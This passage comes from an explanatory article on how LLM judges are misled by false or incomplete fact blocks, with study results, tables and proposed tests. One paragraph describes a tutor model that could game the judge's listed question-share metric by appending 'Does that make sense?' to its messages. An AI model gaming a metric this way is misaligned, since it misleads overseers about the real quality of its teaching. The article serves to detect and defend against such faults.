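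DeepSeek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about them. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. They raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

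DeepSeek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. It could check both, since it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate call. In the tutoring example, a false report that questions had collapsed might prompt the judge to recheck the transcript, while a false report that they had held steady might lead it to stop looking. This is an extrapolation, and a count over 50 messages is harder to check than a line of code.

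Partial coverage can mislead a judge without any false statement. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check whether answers about internet standards cited a document that was still in force. The prompt gave the title, date and abstract of the cited document and of a newer one, from which a judge could often infer that the newer document had replaced the older. In most conditions, the prompt also included a line from a record of replacements. With a complete record, all four judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record. These are the numbers of outdated citations caught among the 24 affected:

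| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as unverified note | Record with warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did better with no record than with an incomplete one presented as reliable. The wording "No replacement recorded" was literally true, but it hardly helped. A fact block could mislead in the same way if it reported no requests for help after the parser had skipped half of the student's messages. For most of the missed citations, the judge did not mention a conflict in its rationale.

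Warning the judges about gaps in the record helped three of them catch most of the errors that the incomplete record had made them miss, which supports putting a coverage line in the fact block. But the warning also brought back false alarms. With the incomplete record, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of the 48 answers that cited an older document still in force. With the warning added, it objected to 8, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have made judges rely on their own reading and ignore the record even where it was correct. When a figure covers only part of a session, fixing the parser or listing the missing messages is therefore better than adding a general warning to every figure.

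### How often models notice

A model may repeat a false figure even when its reasoning mentions a conflict. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a code tool, then altered the numbers the tool returned. When the altered values were between half and twice the true size, sometimes with the sign reversed, the models repeated them in 35.5% of cases on average. They did so almost as often on problems they could solve without the tool. In runs where either of two Qwen models gave a false result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and the correct value at least 64% of the time. Across the code and search tests, only 4.2% of answers that repeated altered content included a warning to the user.

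Six of the models adopted 40.2% of false results from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same results and 3.8% when they appeared as background in the prompt. This is encouraging for injecting numbers rather than giving the judge a code tool, but the models were solving problems, not judging, and could usually do the arithmetic themselves. They adopted 75% to 83% of false search results, which are harder to check from memory, regardless of how the results were presented. A count over a long transcript is probably harder to check than the arithmetic but easier than the search results, since the judge has the evidence but is bad at adding it up.

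Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite problem. They told 13 judges to grade answers by a supplied reference and replaced some of the references with wrong ones. The judges were supposed to follow the reference anyway, but many relied on their own knowledge. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem.

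Judges sometimes accept false information and sometimes reject information they should use. A model's prior knowledge may explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed wrong references more readily on questions about facts that change quickly, where a model's prior beliefs are weaker. A judge has no prior knowledge of how many questions one tutor asked in a private session, so it will probably accept a false count more readily than a false scientific fact, although the study did not test counts.

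Wrong labels can also override a judge's reading. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review 222 business messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when it did not see the old label and 11% when it did. When they gave it wrong labels for 219 messages that the classifier had got right, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With a warning to disregard earlier judgments, accuracy in this second test was 74% whether or not the model saw the wrong labels. The same kind of warning had failed to prevent the drop in numerical scores, so developers have to test a warning on their own task.

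A judge may leave a false fact uncorrected even when the fact doesn't affect its verdict. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) found that models acting as judges in a simulated court adopted an error planted in a lawyer's argument in 2.9% of rulings. They openly corrected it in only 9%, or 25% when the prompt stated that they had a duty to do so. The low adoption rate is reassuring, but a developer who relied on judges to report errors in a fact block would hear about few of them.

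The better remedy is to check the facts separately. Liu and Gao used one call to verify each claim against the code, then showed the judge which claims the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower it when the notes were true. A second model gained 6 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the judge to treat the notes as claims to verify initially raised accuracy from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. For counts, the hand-checked sample described earlier can serve as the separate check.

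### What the list leaves out

Any list of features draws a judge's attention to some parts of a text and away from others. In the tutoring session, the judge has figures for questions and message length. If the tutor teaches a wrong formula in message 84, no figure will show it. The judge might write a well-supported rationale about the fall in questions and never mention the formula.

A preliminary study by Liu and Gao provides a little experimental evidence for this. They tested DeepSeek-chat on 30 pairs of functions, and it judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and 11 with them. When they presented the same notes as a checklist to work through, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right. The model was more likely to call a function safe after completing the list. This was one small test of one model, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

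Their main study suggests that the format may matter more than the presence of other facts. True notes about irrelevant parts of a function left accuracy almost unchanged in the two configurations tested. Giving the judge a fact block as background may therefore do less harm than having it comment on each row. The judge can also write down the session's main strengths and faults before it sees the figures. The fact block's "Not measured" line also helps, though it can only include gaps the developer has thought of.

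Selection becomes a larger problem if the company uses the judge's scores to train the tutor. The tutor could end each of the 57 messages that lack a question mark with "Does that make sense?", which would raise the listed share from 62% to 100% without any change in the teaching. If such endings tend to raise the score, training will make them more common, even if the tutor doesn't know about the fact block.

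A judge that reads the conversation may notice this, which a fixed formula could not do. But it would have to give less weight to a figure that the prompt presents as fact. The company can check for the problem by keeping a few measurements out of the prompt, such as the share of questions that the student answers with some working. If the listed figures improve over several rounds of training while the hidden ones stay flat, the tutor is probably learning to target the listed figures. New scores from teachers would show this more directly but cost more.

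### Tests for each fault

The conditions proposed earlier for a direct test of fabrication can also expose most of these faults. The last row adds a new one:

| Test | Example for the tutoring session | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Altered facts | Give 58% in place of 38% for the last third | The score moves with the false figure and the judge does not dispute it |
| Placebo facts | Give commas per message in the same layout | The score moves at all |
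| Facts removed | Delete the block, or one row of it | The judge catches more unlisted faults, or agrees better with teachers |
| Facts after a first verdict | Ask for a score, show the block, then ask again | Scores move away from the teachers' scores |

Altered facts should go in both directions, because Liu and Gao's judges treated good and bad news so differently. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of whether a judge follows false facts. A judge that gives nearly every session a two can't be pushed much lower, so it would look immune to a false report of a decline. Liu and Gao instead measure how far verdicts move towards the false claim:

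$$\Delta = P(\text{verdict that fits the claim} \mid \text{false claim}) - P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{true facts}).$$

A value of zero means the false claim had the same effect as the truth, and a negative value means it backfired. The seven new models in the study averaged +0.11 for false assurances and −0.06 for false alarms. A judge's leaning still limits how far it can move, so the tutoring company should include sessions with a wide range of scores.

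To test for a poor proxy, the company can remove the question row from sessions with many instances of "Does that make sense?", where the listed share and the real share differ most. If the judge agrees with teachers better on these sessions without the row, the row is harming its judgments of them, even if it helps on average. To test for selection, the company can plant a fault that no row measures, such as a wrong formula, and compare how often the judge catches it with and without the block, again using clean copies of the sessions as controls.

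Showing the model the facts after its first verdict reveals how much they change its judgment. Some sessions should get placebo facts at that stage, because a second request can change the verdict whatever the facts say. In Liu and Gao's preliminary study, asking the model to reconsider in light of the notes changed seven verdicts, and in five of those the model then wrongly flagged a repaired function.

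Having the judge audit the text before it sees any notes may also work well in normal use. In Liu and Gao's later experiments, true notes raised the model's accuracy by 5 percentage points when it had first audited each function without them. No other presentation they tried made true notes measurably useful. This order gave little protection against false assurances, so a developer who adopts it still has to check the figures.
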